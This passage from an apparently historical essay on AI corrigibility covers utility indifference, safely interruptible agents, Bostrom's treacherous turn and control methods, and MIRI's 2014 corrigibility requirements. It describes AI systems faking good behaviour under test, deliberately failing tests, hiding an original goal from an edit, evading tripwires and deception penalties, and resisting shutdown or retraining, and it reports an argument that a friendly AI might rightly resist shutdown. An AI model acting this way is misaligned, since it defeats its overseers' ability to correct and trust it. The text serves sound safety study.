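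Several readers thought this left too much to the designers. One complained that the AI merely holds still while people force values into it, and wouldn't resist a saboteur or an accident. It might even replace its goal with one that took up less memory. Armstrong answered that such changes wouldn't count as permitted. Another worried that an AI with a good goal would let anyone who pressed the right buttons switch it to making paperclips. He argued that a truly friendly AI ought to worry about who controlled those buttons.

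Armstrong's answer deals with the thief who breaks in, but not with one who steals a programmer's password. If the designers defined a legitimate change as one made with the password, the thief's change is legitimate and the agent is compensated for it, so the agent had no reason to guard the password beforehand. A later post, *Learning values versus indifference*, makes much the same point when it compares indifference with ordinary value learning. An indifferent agent has no incentive to manipulate the learning process or preserve it.

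Yudkowsky's 2001 design would have let the AI reject an edit that it traced to a lie. Armstrong's agent considers only the route by which an edit arrives. That makes it easier for its programmers to overrule, which is useful when the agent's judgment needs correcting, but they have to define the route correctly. Armstrong admitted on LessWrong that the formula doesn't specify when values should change, and that an agent with a stupid criterion will change its values stupidly.

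### Later versions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) applied a related idea to machines that learn by trial and error. An operator sometimes presses a red button to interrupt such a machine, and if interruptions reduce its reward, it may learn to disable the button. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some learning algorithms don't have this problem.

The difference lies in how an algorithm estimates the value of an action. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for going through a door, but half the time an operator turns it back and it gets nothing. A longer route that avoids the operator gives a reward of 8. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values reaching the door by the best action available next, which is going through, so it gives the door a value of 10. Sarsa, also a standard algorithm, uses what the robot actually does next, including when the operator forces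 it to turn back. It values the door at 5, so the robot learns to take the longer route. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a simple change makes Sarsa safe too. MIRI's announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), describes the work as a new angle of attack on corrigibility.

Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the theorem applies only where the states the agent reasons about exclude the agent itself and the shutdown signal. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because it models both. The theorem is therefore narrower than newspaper reports of "Google's big red button" implied.

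Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke returned to the replacement of goals in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards*, where they call it seamless transition. Their example is a robot that is supposed to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the visitors are under 18, and judging age by appearance is right two times out of three. The robot gains 1 for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband. It loses 1 if it asks for identification, and 1 if a human, who checks one visitor in a hundred, finds that it made a mistake. It expects about 0.50 per visitor if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody.

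With the corrective reward, the robot at the door no longer gains reward from later drinks. It judges by appearance because the expected penalty is 1/300, compared with 1/200 for giving everybody a wristband. About a third of its wristbands still go to people under 18, because asking for identification would reduce its reward far more than the occasional penalty does. The correction stops one goal from distorting the other but does not fix the faults in either goal.

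Armstrong and O'Rourke also found that the correction isn't stable, because an agent that deleted it would expect no gain or loss. They suggested subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal. In the earlier example, subtracting 99% makes a change to *v* worth 10.04 and a change to *w* worth 11, so the agent again has some reason to prefer the easy goal.

Carey and Everitt describe a remedy for the agent's failure to prepare, called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Her agent plans for both receiving an instruction and not receiving one, and gives each case a fixed weight that its actions can't change. If the plank machine worked this way, it would weigh one more plank against the loss of the oak, and would still gain nothing by influencing its programmers. So Armstrong's formula requires the agent to disregard its future goal, but indifference in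 general may not. However, Carey and Everitt discuss only shutdown, where the designers know the alternative in advance. To prepare an agent for a new goal, the designers would have to specify beforehand which goals it might receive, and people often correct a machine for reasons they hadn't foreseen. Neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to keep people properly informed.

Hudson's proposal resembles Armstrong's compensation. He lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, so it has no reason to use resources to prevent them. He then rewards each action with the value the agent predicts it would have if the agent refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Suppose going directly to a target is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down, and first pressing a button that disables shutdown requests reduces this to 9. Going directly and accepting shutdown then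 earns 10 plus the bonus, the highest reward available. The agent gets this reward when it chooses the action, so it doesn't need to be compensated after its goal has changed.

Hudson reports that the method worked in small simulated grids, and that a version written into language models' prompts made them much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down. The method covers only updates that arrive through "designated channels", so designers still have to decide which changes are legitimate. Hudson also claims that the method doesn't reduce performance, but his theorem measures performance by the original goal and only until an update signal arrives. It therefore doesn't count any damage the agent does before the signal to things its new goal would protect.

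## Bostrom's Superintelligence on weakening a system or choosing its motives

Armstrong's schemes each remove one incentive, such as the incentive to block an edit. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) surveyed the wider problem of how to control a machine far more intelligent than people. He compared it to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which an employer wants an employee to act in the employer's interest. The sponsors of an AI project have this problem with the people they hire, and can use familiar remedies such as contracts and audits. The project then has a similar problem with its machine, but no familiar remedies. Bostrom called this second problem the control problem.

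Before he presented any methods of control, Bostrom argued that employers' main way of judging staff, watching them work, would fail with a sufficiently capable machine.

### The treacherous turn

Programmers might keep a new AI in a restricted test environment and release it once it has behaved well for long enough. An AI with good goals will behave well there, but so will one with bad goals if it understands that its release depends on good behavior. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for what may follow, in which the AI cooperates while it is weak, perhaps more smoothly as it becomes more intelligent, then acts on its real goals without warning once people can no longer stop it.

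To see how this affects the evidence, suppose the programmers think good and bad goals equally likely, and expect an AI with bad goals to give itself away in one test out of ten. If the AI passes 20 tests, the probability that its goals are bad falls from 50% to

0.9²⁰ / (1 + 0.9²⁰) ≈ 11%.

But if an AI with bad goals can recognize the tests and always passes them, the probability stays at 50% however many there are. It can even rise if an AI with good goals would sometimes fail through clumsiness. If AIs with good goals fail one test in 20 on average, 20 passes in a row make it about 74% likely that the goals are bad.

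The AI's behaviour can change even if its goals don't. Operators who test the stamp collector while an attempt to disable its off switch would have a 20% chance of success will see perfect obedience, but the same collector will tamper with the switch once that chance passes about 56%.

Bostrom thought closer monitoring might not help. An AI could deliberately fail some tests of its abilities to avoid alarming anyone. Programmers might secretly read its source code and follow its internal workings, but a sufficiently intelligent AI would suspect this and adjust its thinking.

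He also described a version in which the AI lets people shut it down because it expects them to give their next system a similar goal. It malfunctions in a way that seems to teach them something reassuring, so they scrap it and trust its successor more than they should. An AI can therefore accept shutdown as part of a plan that its operators would oppose.

In another version, the AI's early good behaviour is sincere. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and while its powers are limited, it can only do this by behaving as he likes. Later it becomes able to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain, which serves the goal better. The programmers could learn very little from its earlier behaviour about what it would do with more options.

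Some of the book's critics still thought correction would be easy. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, quotes two. The science writer Brian Clegg wanted more attention to ways of pulling the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, wrote that if AIs make decisions people regret, people will change their algorithms, as they always have. Both assume that people will notice a bad decision in time to correct it, and the treacherous turn is an argument against that assumption. Kelly also couldn't see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable, a question Bostrom answers with goal-content integrity.

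The treacherous turn shows that good behaviour is compatible with bad goals, but not that the combination is likely. An AI also has to become good at concealment, and it may get caught before then. That would warn its programmers, but if they respond by adjusting the AI until the bad behaviour stops, they may have corrected its goals or only taught it to hide them.

### Eight methods in two groups

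Bostrom looked for methods that don't depend on observing good behaviour, and wanted them in place before a system became superintelligent. He divided them into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), explains that capability control is meant to keep an AI from posing a threat, whatever its motives. The methods differ in how much they rely on the system's cooperation.

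| Method | What the designers do | What they assume about the system's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability control** | | |
| Boxing | Confine the system so that it can affect the world only through a restricted channel | None, as long as the confinement holds |
| Incentive methods | Arrange its surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals | It cooperates while this pays |
| Stunting | Limit its intellect or its information | None, as long as it can't overcome the limits |
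| Tripwires | Test it, perhaps secretly, and shut it down at signs of danger | None, but it must not know how to avoid the tests |
| **Motivation selection** | | |
| Direct specification | Write its goals or rules explicitly | It follows what they wrote, including the mistakes |
| Domesticity | Give it goals that limit its ambitions and activities | It keeps within the limits willingly |
| Indirect normativity | Specify a way of working out the right goals or rules | It carries out the procedure and adopts the result |
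| Augmentation | Start with a system that has acceptable motives and make it more intelligent | Its good motives survive the change |

Asimov's laws of robotics are an example of direct specification, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an example of indirect normativity. Augmentation might start with a person or with a detailed computer simulation of a human brain.

Incentive methods can fail when the system's options change. One proposal was to reward an AI with tokens, protected by cryptography so that it couldn't forge them, and to make it discount future rewards steeply. Suppose it gets one token a day for cooperating, and each day's delay halves a token's value to it. Cooperating forever is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. A plot that takes 30 days to prepare and then yields a million tokens a day is worth 2,000,000 / 2³⁰ today, which is less than 0.002. A 1% risk of immediate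 detection, with the loss of all later tokens, would reduce the AI's expected reward by about 0.02, so it cooperates. If it finds a plot that takes only ten days to prepare, that plot is worth nearly 2,000, so it stops cooperating.

The idea of tripwires predates Bostrom's book. In Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), a published conversation, the programmer and philanthropist Jaan Tallinn asked for research on automatic mechanisms that an AI would not notice and that would shut it down if it departed from expected behaviour. Bostrom's tripwires can check a system's behaviour, ability or internal workings. They can also include bait, an apparent opportunity that only a badly motivated AI would take. Tripwires are the part of his classification most like an off switch, but a machine triggers the shutdown instead of a person. Wiener's objection to failsafe devices applies to them too.

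### Stunting

Designers can stunt an AI by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or restricting its information. A stunted system may have strong reasons to resist correction but be unable to. Yudkowsky had ruled out such safeguards in 2001.

Bostrom saw a dilemma in how far to stunt an AI's abilities. An AI stunted too little may be clever enough to find a way to make itself cleverer, and the limits then no longer hold. Too much stunting leaves ordinary software that can't do the work people wanted a superintelligence for. Designers have to find a level in between, and they can't safely do so by raising the AI's intelligence until something goes wrong.

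Restricting information looks more promising, because an AI that knows about only one subject might be brilliant at it and otherwise harmless. Bostrom's example is an AI with no sensors and a database about peptide chemistry. He argued that any body of data also contains information about things outside its official subject. The AI could infer what chemists know and consider important from their choice of experiments. It could infer what instruments they have from the measurements, and so learn something about the industry that makes the instruments and the people who use them. Even without a database, an AI might learn about its makers by examining its own code and circuits. How much a real system could infer this way is an open question, but designers who rely on its ignorance have to be sure of the answer.

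One member of the reading group proposed stunting an AI selectively. A monitoring program would keep it from learning about forbidden subjects, including weapons, chip design and programming languages, and would interrupt any thought that came too close to them. The AI could still make a good household robot. Another member replied that the kind of structured reasoning used in programming may be inseparable from general intelligence, and that an AI unable to edit its own code might build a better mind in its memory. The monitor would also need to be fairly intelligent to recognize forbidden thoughts in forms nobody has seen before.

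Even if stunting works, somebody else may build an unstunted AI. *Superintelligence 13* compares boxing, stunting and tripwires to slowing AI research, which gains time but does not provide a way to use a superintelligence safely. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a restricted AI could help people reach a more stable situation. Bostrom himself regarded capability control as a temporary measure, useful mainly while designers work on the system's motives.

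### Domesticity and reduced impact

Bostrom argued for domesticity on the grounds that it seems hopeless to specify what a superintelligence should do in every situation, but designers might manage to do so for one narrow situation. His main example was the Oracle. In their 2012 paper, Bostrom, Armstrong and Sandberg had concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

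Even a modest-sounding goal can lead an AI to make enormous plans. Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing equipment to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. An Oracle that wants only to give accurate answers has a similar reason to acquire computers, and also a reason to make sure that people ask it easy questions. Limiting how much an AI has to produce doesn't help much. If its goal is to make exactly a million paperclips, it can never be completely certain that it has done so, and it may keep building equipment to recount them.

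A reader in the group suggested that the AI halt and wait for instructions once it was 99.95% sure that it had improved its objective by at least 1%. This stopping rule removes the reason to go on counting forever. But a plan to build 10,000 factories may satisfy the rule as well as a small plan does, so the rule alone doesn't keep the AI's activities small.

Armstrong tried to penalize large effects directly. In LessWrong posts from 2012 he looked for ways to define a "reduced impact" AI, and in a follow-up early in 2013 he noted that this was what Bostrom called domesticity. With a weight added, such an AI maximizes

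*u* − *kR*,

where *u* rewards an ordinary task, *R* measures the AI's effect on the rest of the world, and *k* is the weight on that effect. In the version he thought most promising, *R* is low if discovering that the AI had never been switched on would make little difference to what one should believe about the rest of the world. A chance event decides whether to switch it on, so that this comparison makes sense, much as the random signal did in his 2010 proposal.

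Suppose an AI gets 1 for making a paperclip and has the following options.

| Plan | Chance of success | Effect, *R* | Score if *k* = 0 | Score if *k* = 0.001 | Score if *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make one and check it once | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.989 | −0.01 |
| Build factories and sensors to make sure | 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | about −999 | about −999,999 |

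Without a penalty, the AI builds the factories for a gain of less than 0.01. With a moderate penalty, it makes one paperclip, and with a heavy one, it does nothing. Stunting involves the same tradeoff between safety and usefulness, but here the AI stays within the limit because of its goals.

The result depends on measuring the effect correctly. Suppose the AI could persuade someone else to build the factories by sending one e-mail, and the measure counted only the e-mail, with an effect of 1. When *k* is 0.001, this plan scores 0.998999, which is higher than the score for making a single paperclip. Bostrom warned that a measure of impact would produce bad trade-offs if it didn't match people's idea of what is large or small.

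A good measure of impact also causes trouble for an Oracle, because people ask questions to change things. A correct answer about how to cure malaria would have an enormous effect, so the AI might prefer to give a useless one. Bostrom suggested exempting effects that follow incidentally from accurate answers that don't manipulate anyone. But this exemption requires a definition of manipulation, much as Christiano's alternative to Armstrong's value-change scheme required an account of what people would say freely.

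Domesticity may make an AI easier to switch off. Once the machine in the table has made its paperclip, it loses almost nothing if somebody unplugs it. But it may not let its programmers give it a different goal. Suppose they want it to work on vaccines, which would have an effect of 10,000. If *R* includes what the machine does after the edit, its present function gives the edit a penalty of 10. A small, quiet act of sabotage may score better, in which case the penalty on large effects gives the machine a reason to resist the edit.

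### The argument over tool AI

All of this assumes that a very capable AI pursues goals. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned that assumption in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (May 2012), where he explained why he did not support the institute. He used the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program has no goal that would be served by tricking the user into taking the route.

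Karnofsky called such a program a tool, as opposed to an agent. Given a fixed set of data, both calculate which action would maximize some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. He thought the calculation and the execution were separate pieces of code in nearly all modern software, so a programmer could leave out the execution.

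*Tools versus agents*, a post written in response, gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everybody and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, but a person who read both on a screen would presumably choose the second.

Karnofsky distinguished a tool from the Oracle of the 2012 paper, which he described as an agent trapped in a box. He complained that Omohundro had also assumed his conclusion, by defining artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to achieve by acting in the world.

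Karnofsky answered several objections he expected, which the LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces. He argued that if a tool needed more data, it could report this and people could decide how to collect the data. If people wanted the tool to improve itself, they could run the process for a fixed number of rounds and get a better tool. Anyone who built an agent to win a race for power would already be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to use the Singularity Institute's safety theory.

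Yudkowsky replied the following month that "just make suggestions" was an English phrase and not yet a design. Google Maps can search a road network with known methods, but a machine that plans cures or inventions can't examine every possible action, and may have to do original research and write new programs to find a good one. He pointed out that mathematicians and programmers took decades to show that any Rubik's cube position can be solved in at most 20 moves, although anyone can check what a given move does.

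The display is also a problem because people may be unable to check the tool's reasoning, for example when it recommends a DNA sequence and says the resulting protein will cure cancer. The designers could score each explanation by how well it makes the user's beliefs match reality. A LessWrong reader had shown how this could go wrong with a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that he will certainly die soon, he kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost. The answer would score well because the patient believed the prediction and it was accurate.

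The disagreement partly depends on what the tool predicts. In the 2011 conversation, Tallinn had remarked that the prediction step in Karnofsky's sketch of such a program hid a lot of detail. A reader of the post on Objection 2 later made the point more precise. The program might calculate what would happen if people carried out a plan, or what would happen if it displayed the plan. If it calculates the effects of displaying the plan, then displaying it is itself an action, which the program chooses for its effect on whoever reads the plan, as an ordinary Oracle does. Karnofsky's tool has to calculate the effects of carrying out the plan, and the designers have to write that difference into the calculation.

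Yudkowsky also denied that people would naturally prefer tools. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their brakes without asking, because a person would be too slow. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post said he routinely wrote programs to answer a question and, once they were reliable, let them act with as little human input as possible. Developers have since done much the same with language models, which began by producing text and now often run commands.

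Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both qualified their positions. Karnofsky allowed that people might gradually give a tool more autonomy. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that he didn't "completely deny the existence of a safety differential" between tools and agents. In a later exchange, Karnofsky argued that programmers had often made complicated software understandable through good displays. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms and was much harder to explain than Google Maps.

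In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom mostly sided with Yudkowsky. He argued that a powerful search can be dangerous even in a program that nobody designed as an agent, because it may find solutions that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The successful design had no oscillator of its own and used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. The researchers understood the result only after examining it closely, even though the search had no goals concerning those computers and wasn't hiding anything. Bostrom thought it might be better to build an agent deliberately than to let something like one emerge from a search.

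A tool in Karnofsky's sense is as easy to correct as the payroll program, because it neither acts nor predicts that it will be edited. Like Wiener's translation machine, it works well as long as an expert can tell which suggestion is best. In Yudkowsky's examples, people would have to accept plans on trust, so being free to reject a plan protects them much less.

### Motivational scaffolding

If designers can't write the right goals into a primitive AI, they might start it with goals they can write and replace them later. Bostrom called this motivational scaffolding in chapter 12. The AI develops under a simple temporary goal system until it can represent more complicated ideas, such as human welfare. The programmers then install the goals they want, which guide the AI as it becomes superintelligent. Value learning, by contrast, keeps one final goal throughout and lets the AI learn what that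 goal means.

The programmers plan to replace the temporary goals, but the AI treats them as its final goals, so goal-content integrity gives it a reason to prevent the replacement. Bostrom thought it might do so by force or by quietly undermining the programmers' work.

The programmers therefore have to change the AI's goals after it can understand the new ones and before it can stop the change. Future of Life Institute's *Friendly AI Aligning Goals* (2017) describes this as the period between "when it's too dumb to get you and too smart to let you". Children spend years in such a period, but a machine might pass through it in days or hours. Suppose an AI can represent the new goals at an ability of 40 on some scale and can defeat its programmers at 60. The programmers have almost three years if its ability doubles every five years, but only 14 hours if it doubles every day. They have no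 time if the AI can defeat them before it can represent the new goals.

Bostrom suggested lengthening this period by selective stunting, in which the designers would hold back the AI's talent for strategy and scheming while letting it develop the concepts it needs for its new goals. But to understand human welfare, an AI has to know a good deal about what people want and how they react, and it could also use that knowledge to manipulate them.

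His other suggestion is the closest the book comes to corrigibility. The temporary goals could include welcoming the programmers' guidance and letting them replace any of the AI's current goals. They could also include being open about its values and plans, keeping its design easy to understand, and using few computing resources. An AI with these goals would not only allow its programmers to correct it but help them do so.

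Bostrom listed this as a precaution but did not work out how to write such a goal. If the AI values the replacement itself, it may try to bring it about early. If it values the programmers' approval, it may find an easier way to get that. If it also has some ordinary task, the designers have to decide how much of that task it will give up to let them interfere. Armstrong tried to calculate that amount in his work on changes of value. The scaffold also ends when the programmers install the final goals, which needn't include any willingness to accept further changes. If they later discover that they chose badly, they may be unable to reverse the choice, like Yudkowsky's Last Judge after giving approval.

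### Where accepting correction belongs

Bostrom's division into capability control and motivation selection helps show what happens when a method fails. If an AI can get out of its box, safety depends entirely on its goals, and the box is the only protection if those goals are wrong. Bostrom therefore recommended combining the two, for example by confining a domestic AI that also had no wish to get out.

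Bostrom's classification has no single category for accepting correction. Utility indifference, for example, counts as motivation selection because it alters a utility function, but it does not improve the AI's goals. Its purpose is to keep the explosives, a form of capability control, in working order. The book mentions utility indifference only in passing, and neither chapter 9 nor chapter 12 gives it a heading.

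Other parts of the subject are also scattered through the book. Tripwires, which shut a system down, are in one half of chapter 9. Chapter 12 includes, among its precautions for scaffolding, giving the system the goal of letting programmers change its goals. The same chapter describes Yudkowsky's external reference semantics in a box on value learning.

Any of the four kinds of motivation selection could also produce an AI that refuses correction. An AI with a directly specified goal would protect that goal for the reasons Omohundro gave. A domestic AI may resist being given a more ambitious goal, and an AI that has worked out the right values indirectly may conclude that its programmers are mistaken. An augmented human might not want anyone to edit his mind. Designers who choose one of these methods still have to decide separately what the AI should do when they try to change it.

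Bostrom did not think a good AI would necessarily let people shut it down. In his discussion of the treacherous turn, he remarked that friendly AIs might also devise escape plans as they matured and gained confidence in their judgement. Such a system "might be making a mistake if it allowed us to shut it down", since people might then build a worse one. This follows if the AI really is friendly and knows it, but an unfriendly AI that mistakenly believed itself friendly would reason in the same way.

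In the book's preface, Bostrom wrote that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, and that they would probably get only one chance. This may explain why he gave so little space to correcting a system afterward. He treated this resistance mainly as a reason to choose the right motives beforehand. The 2017 text on aligning goals instead presents corrigibility, by then an established term, as an alternative to loading the right goals in time.

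## How the problem got its name and definition in 2014

By early 2014, no single term covered the whole problem, which ranged from a working off switch to a machine's honesty about its plans. Armstrong wrote about indifference, and Yudkowsky had once written about a "correctable utility function", but each term named only part of the problem.

### A name from Facebook

In October 2013, Yudkowsky planned to write up several unsolved problems in Friendly AI soon and thought he might post the first draft on Facebook, according to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). By May 2014, he was asking his Facebook readers what to call one such problem. Robert Miles, who later became known for his videos about AI safety, suggested "Corrigible Reasoning", using "corrigible" in its dictionary sense of capable of being corrected, rectified or reformed. He added that AIs without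 this property would be "Incorrigible".

The paper stays close to this suggestion, though it doesn't mention Miles. Soares and colleagues write of "a corrigible reasoner" and say that designers must avert incorrigible behaviour in any agent meant to have much autonomy. MIRI released the paper in October, after the workshop on AI and ethics had accepted it, and Soares presented it there in January 2015. The workshop had also accepted Armstrong's paper on motivated value selection, which the corrigibility paper cites as the source of its indifference technique.

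Some years later, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a technical discussion site linked to LessWrong, credited the term to Miles. Yudkowsky objected in the comments. He remembered coining it himself after some brainstorming, possibly at a MIRI workshop, but warned that his memory for such things was poor. Another reader was 94% sure that Miles had suggested it on Facebook, and somebody then found the comment. Yudkowsky accepted that Miles had invented the word, but said that naming a concept was different from inventing it. He proposed describing the word as Miles's name for ideas that people had already discussed at MIRI, and the post's author changed the text. Paul Christiano had already written in his 2017 post *Corrigibility* that he believed Yudkowsky had introduced the concept and Miles had named it.

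The Facebook comment establishes who suggested the word, but it is less clear who contributed what to the concept, because there is little public record of the discussions at MIRI before the paper appeared. Yudkowsky didn't say in his recollection when they took place or who took part, and he had just turned out to be wrong about the word. His published work is better evidence, since it shows that since 2001 he had wanted an AI to accept changes to its goals. But Koen Holtman, who has designed agents meant to satisfy the paper's conditions, credits the indifference methods to Armstrong, who worked at FHI. "Ideas discussed at MIRI" therefore describes only part of what went into the paper.

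### The four requirements

The paper's abstract calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the usual incentives to resist. The main text also counts a system that merely tolerates correction, but requires any corrigible system to do four specific things.

Each of the four requirements has forerunners, though the paper seldom acknowledges them. It cites only eight works, including Omohundro's 2008 paper, two works by Bostrom and a forthcoming one by Armstrong. It attributes the phrase "goal-content integrity" to Omohundro, although the phrase was Bostrom's. It does not cite *Creating Friendly AI*, Wiener or Good. Where a requirement clearly resembles an older text, we mostly have to guess whether that text influenced it. The exceptions are Yudkowsky's and Armstrong's own earlier works, which they almost certainly remembered.

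The first requirement is that the system at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. The AI Yudkowsky described in 2001 would accept edits from programmers it trusted. Armstrong had applied one technique to an agent's destruction in 2010 and to the replacement of its goals in 2014. Soares and colleagues treat both shutting a system down and changing its goals as correction. They call shutdown "a brute form of correction" and study it as a small version of the larger problem.

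They also drop the condition that the agent must find the correction convincing. An agent that maximizes one utility function, U, may learn that its programmers meant to give it another, U*, but it still has the usual reason to prevent the change. MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), compares this to people who keep using contraception after learning that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. A corrigible agent has to accept correction even when it understands what its programmers wanted and its own goals favour something else.

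The second requirement is that the system must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2001 rule against concealment. Bostrom had shown what could happen without such a rule in his account of the treacherous turn, and Armstrong had added the case of an agent that steers its teachers towards convenient values. Yudkowsky's rule was an injunction, an extra safeguard in case the rest of the design went wrong. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive, which is much harder to build.

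The Arbital article later gave an example that involves both of the first two requirements. Programmers try to replace an AI's utility function, and the AI lets them believe they have succeeded while hiding the original in its code. The AI appears to have tolerated the edit, so it would pass a test that checked only for resistance.

Third, the system should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tell the programmers about the damage. This requirement has the weakest precedents in earlier writing. Good's docile machine would tell people how to control it, and Yudkowsky's AI would correct accidental changes to its own goal system, such as the stray letter in "frqendly", but neither writer asked a machine to maintain equipment meant to stop it. In Armstrong's 2010 proposal, people had to maintain the explosives themselves, and the AI had no reason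 to help.

The paper does little with this third requirement after stating it. Its mathematical model of a shutdown button doesn't require the agent to repair the button or report a fault. This requirement had the least history, and it was the first to become optional, when the LessWrong article later left such repair and reporting out of its main specification.

The fourth requirement is that the system preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. It may build new agents only if they are corrigible too. Omohundro had described the difficulty in 2008 with his robot that obeys a one-child rule by building a child without the rule. Armstrong had asked in 2010 whether a self-improving AI would keep its indifference, and Yudkowsky had written in 2004 that correctability needed to survive the AI's changes to itself. These writers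 treated helpers and successors as a way some other safeguard might fail, whereas the paper makes the agent responsible for preventing that failure. As the agent's work comes to depend on more machines, its programmers have more to stop, and the agent is better placed than they are to know where all of it is.

Taken literally, the rule about new agents is either very demanding or hard to interpret. A sorting program that the agent writes for one afternoon's work won't report broken safety measures, but anyone can stop it. The rule presumably serves its purpose if the programmers can still correct the whole system, whatever each part would do by itself.

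Soares and colleagues required corrigibility in any agent intended to attain significant autonomy, and thought that failing to achieve it would be a sufficient reason to abandon a project or method. This is perhaps the largest change from the earlier writing. Yudkowsky in 2001 had expected a finished AI to outgrow its deference, and Bostrom had listed willingness to be corrected as a precaution for the early stages of one method.

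### The case against penalizing deception

Soares and colleagues rejected the obvious approach of meeting the requirements by adding penalties to the agent's utility function, because a penalty leaves the original incentive in place. The agent could lose utility for deceiving its programmers, blocking access to the button or building an agent without one. But an agent that pursues U, and believes its programmers wanted U*, still gains if they wrongly conclude that U and U* are the same. If deception is penalized, the agent has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that fall outside their definition of "deception".

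Suppose the stamp collector collects one stamp a day for 100 days, and its programmers will change its goal after day 10 unless they believe it already has the goal they intended. It expects to collect 10 stamps if it tells them the truth and 100 if it lies. It can also spend five days on a demonstration that is accurate in every detail but misleading overall, and expect to collect 95. The designers set a penalty of 1,000 for deception, but their definition covers only false statements, so the penalty doesn't apply to the demonstration.

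| What the agent does | No penalty | Penalty for deception | Compensation for the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth and is edited | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Lies | 100 | −900 | 100 |
| Stages a misleading demonstration | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The penalty stops the lie and makes the demonstration the best choice. Raising it to a million would change nothing in the last row. The final column replaces the penalty with compensation of the kind Armstrong proposed, in which an edited agent receives the 90 it would otherwise have lost. The demonstration is then a waste of five days. (Lying has no advantage either, but if it costs nothing, the agent has no reason to avoid it.)

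Soares and colleagues also objected that an agent with this incentive will look for gaps in the definition even if there are none. Any code that runs such a search seemed dangerous to them. In their view, programmers who build a system that searches for ways to harm them have already made a mistake, even if they expect the search to fail. They compared this to a toaster whose design will burn the bread. A sensible engineer would change the design rather than add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

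The argument is strongest when the agent knows exactly what the penalty covers. If the agent is unsure, the penalty has more effect than the paper suggests. Suppose the collector thinks there is a chance *d* that the designers' definition covers its demonstration. The demonstration is then worth 95 − 1,000*d*, which is less than the 10 the collector gets for honesty once *d* is above 8.5%. A larger penalty would deter it at a lower chance. But this also discourages honest communication. If a truthful report has a 1% chance of wrongly counting as deceptive, the agent loses 10 on average by making it and does better to report nothing. The deterrent also weakens as the agent gets better at predicting what will count as deceptive.

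The toaster comparison is less convincing than the argument it illustrates. Engineers fit heating appliances with cut-offs that prevent overheating if the ordinary controls fail. A penalty could serve a similar purpose in an agent whose designers had also tried to remove its incentive to deceive. The paper makes a good case against relying on penalties, but its examples don't show that a penalty is useless as a second line of defence. Bostrom had recommended combining methods for this reason, and the paper's remark that a clever agent might defeat any single limitation could support his recommendation.

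Another reply is that deception may be easier to recognize than the paper supposes. Christiano argued in 2017 that judging from a description of a proposed action whether somebody is being misled is a relatively easy prediction problem, compared with devising a strategic deception. He reported that Yudkowsky thought this judgment of "easiness" reflected a human point of view, but Christiano disagreed. If Christiano is right, designers don't need to write a definition of deception for the agent to evade. The agent can learn to predict what its overseer would object to, and its predictions should improve as it becomes more capable.

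Christiano was describing an agent that chooses actions by predicting how much its overseer would approve of them, not defending penalties. Such an agent has no separate goal that deception would serve, whereas a stamp collector with the same detector would still benefit from finding the cases the detector missed. Christiano acknowledged that he had mostly set aside whether the learned predictions would hold up outside the situations the agent was trained on, and he thought training on deliberately difficult cases was the most plausible answer. His argument gives reason to think that a search for gaps is less likely to succeed, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a penalized agent has a reason to search for them.

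The paper's preferred technique, indifference, also works by adding and subtracting utility, but it applies to the result of an action, so the agent gains nothing by finding another way to reach that result. The kind of penalty the paper rejects applies to particular actions, and the agent can look for others that have the same result.

### Error tolerance in MIRI's research agenda

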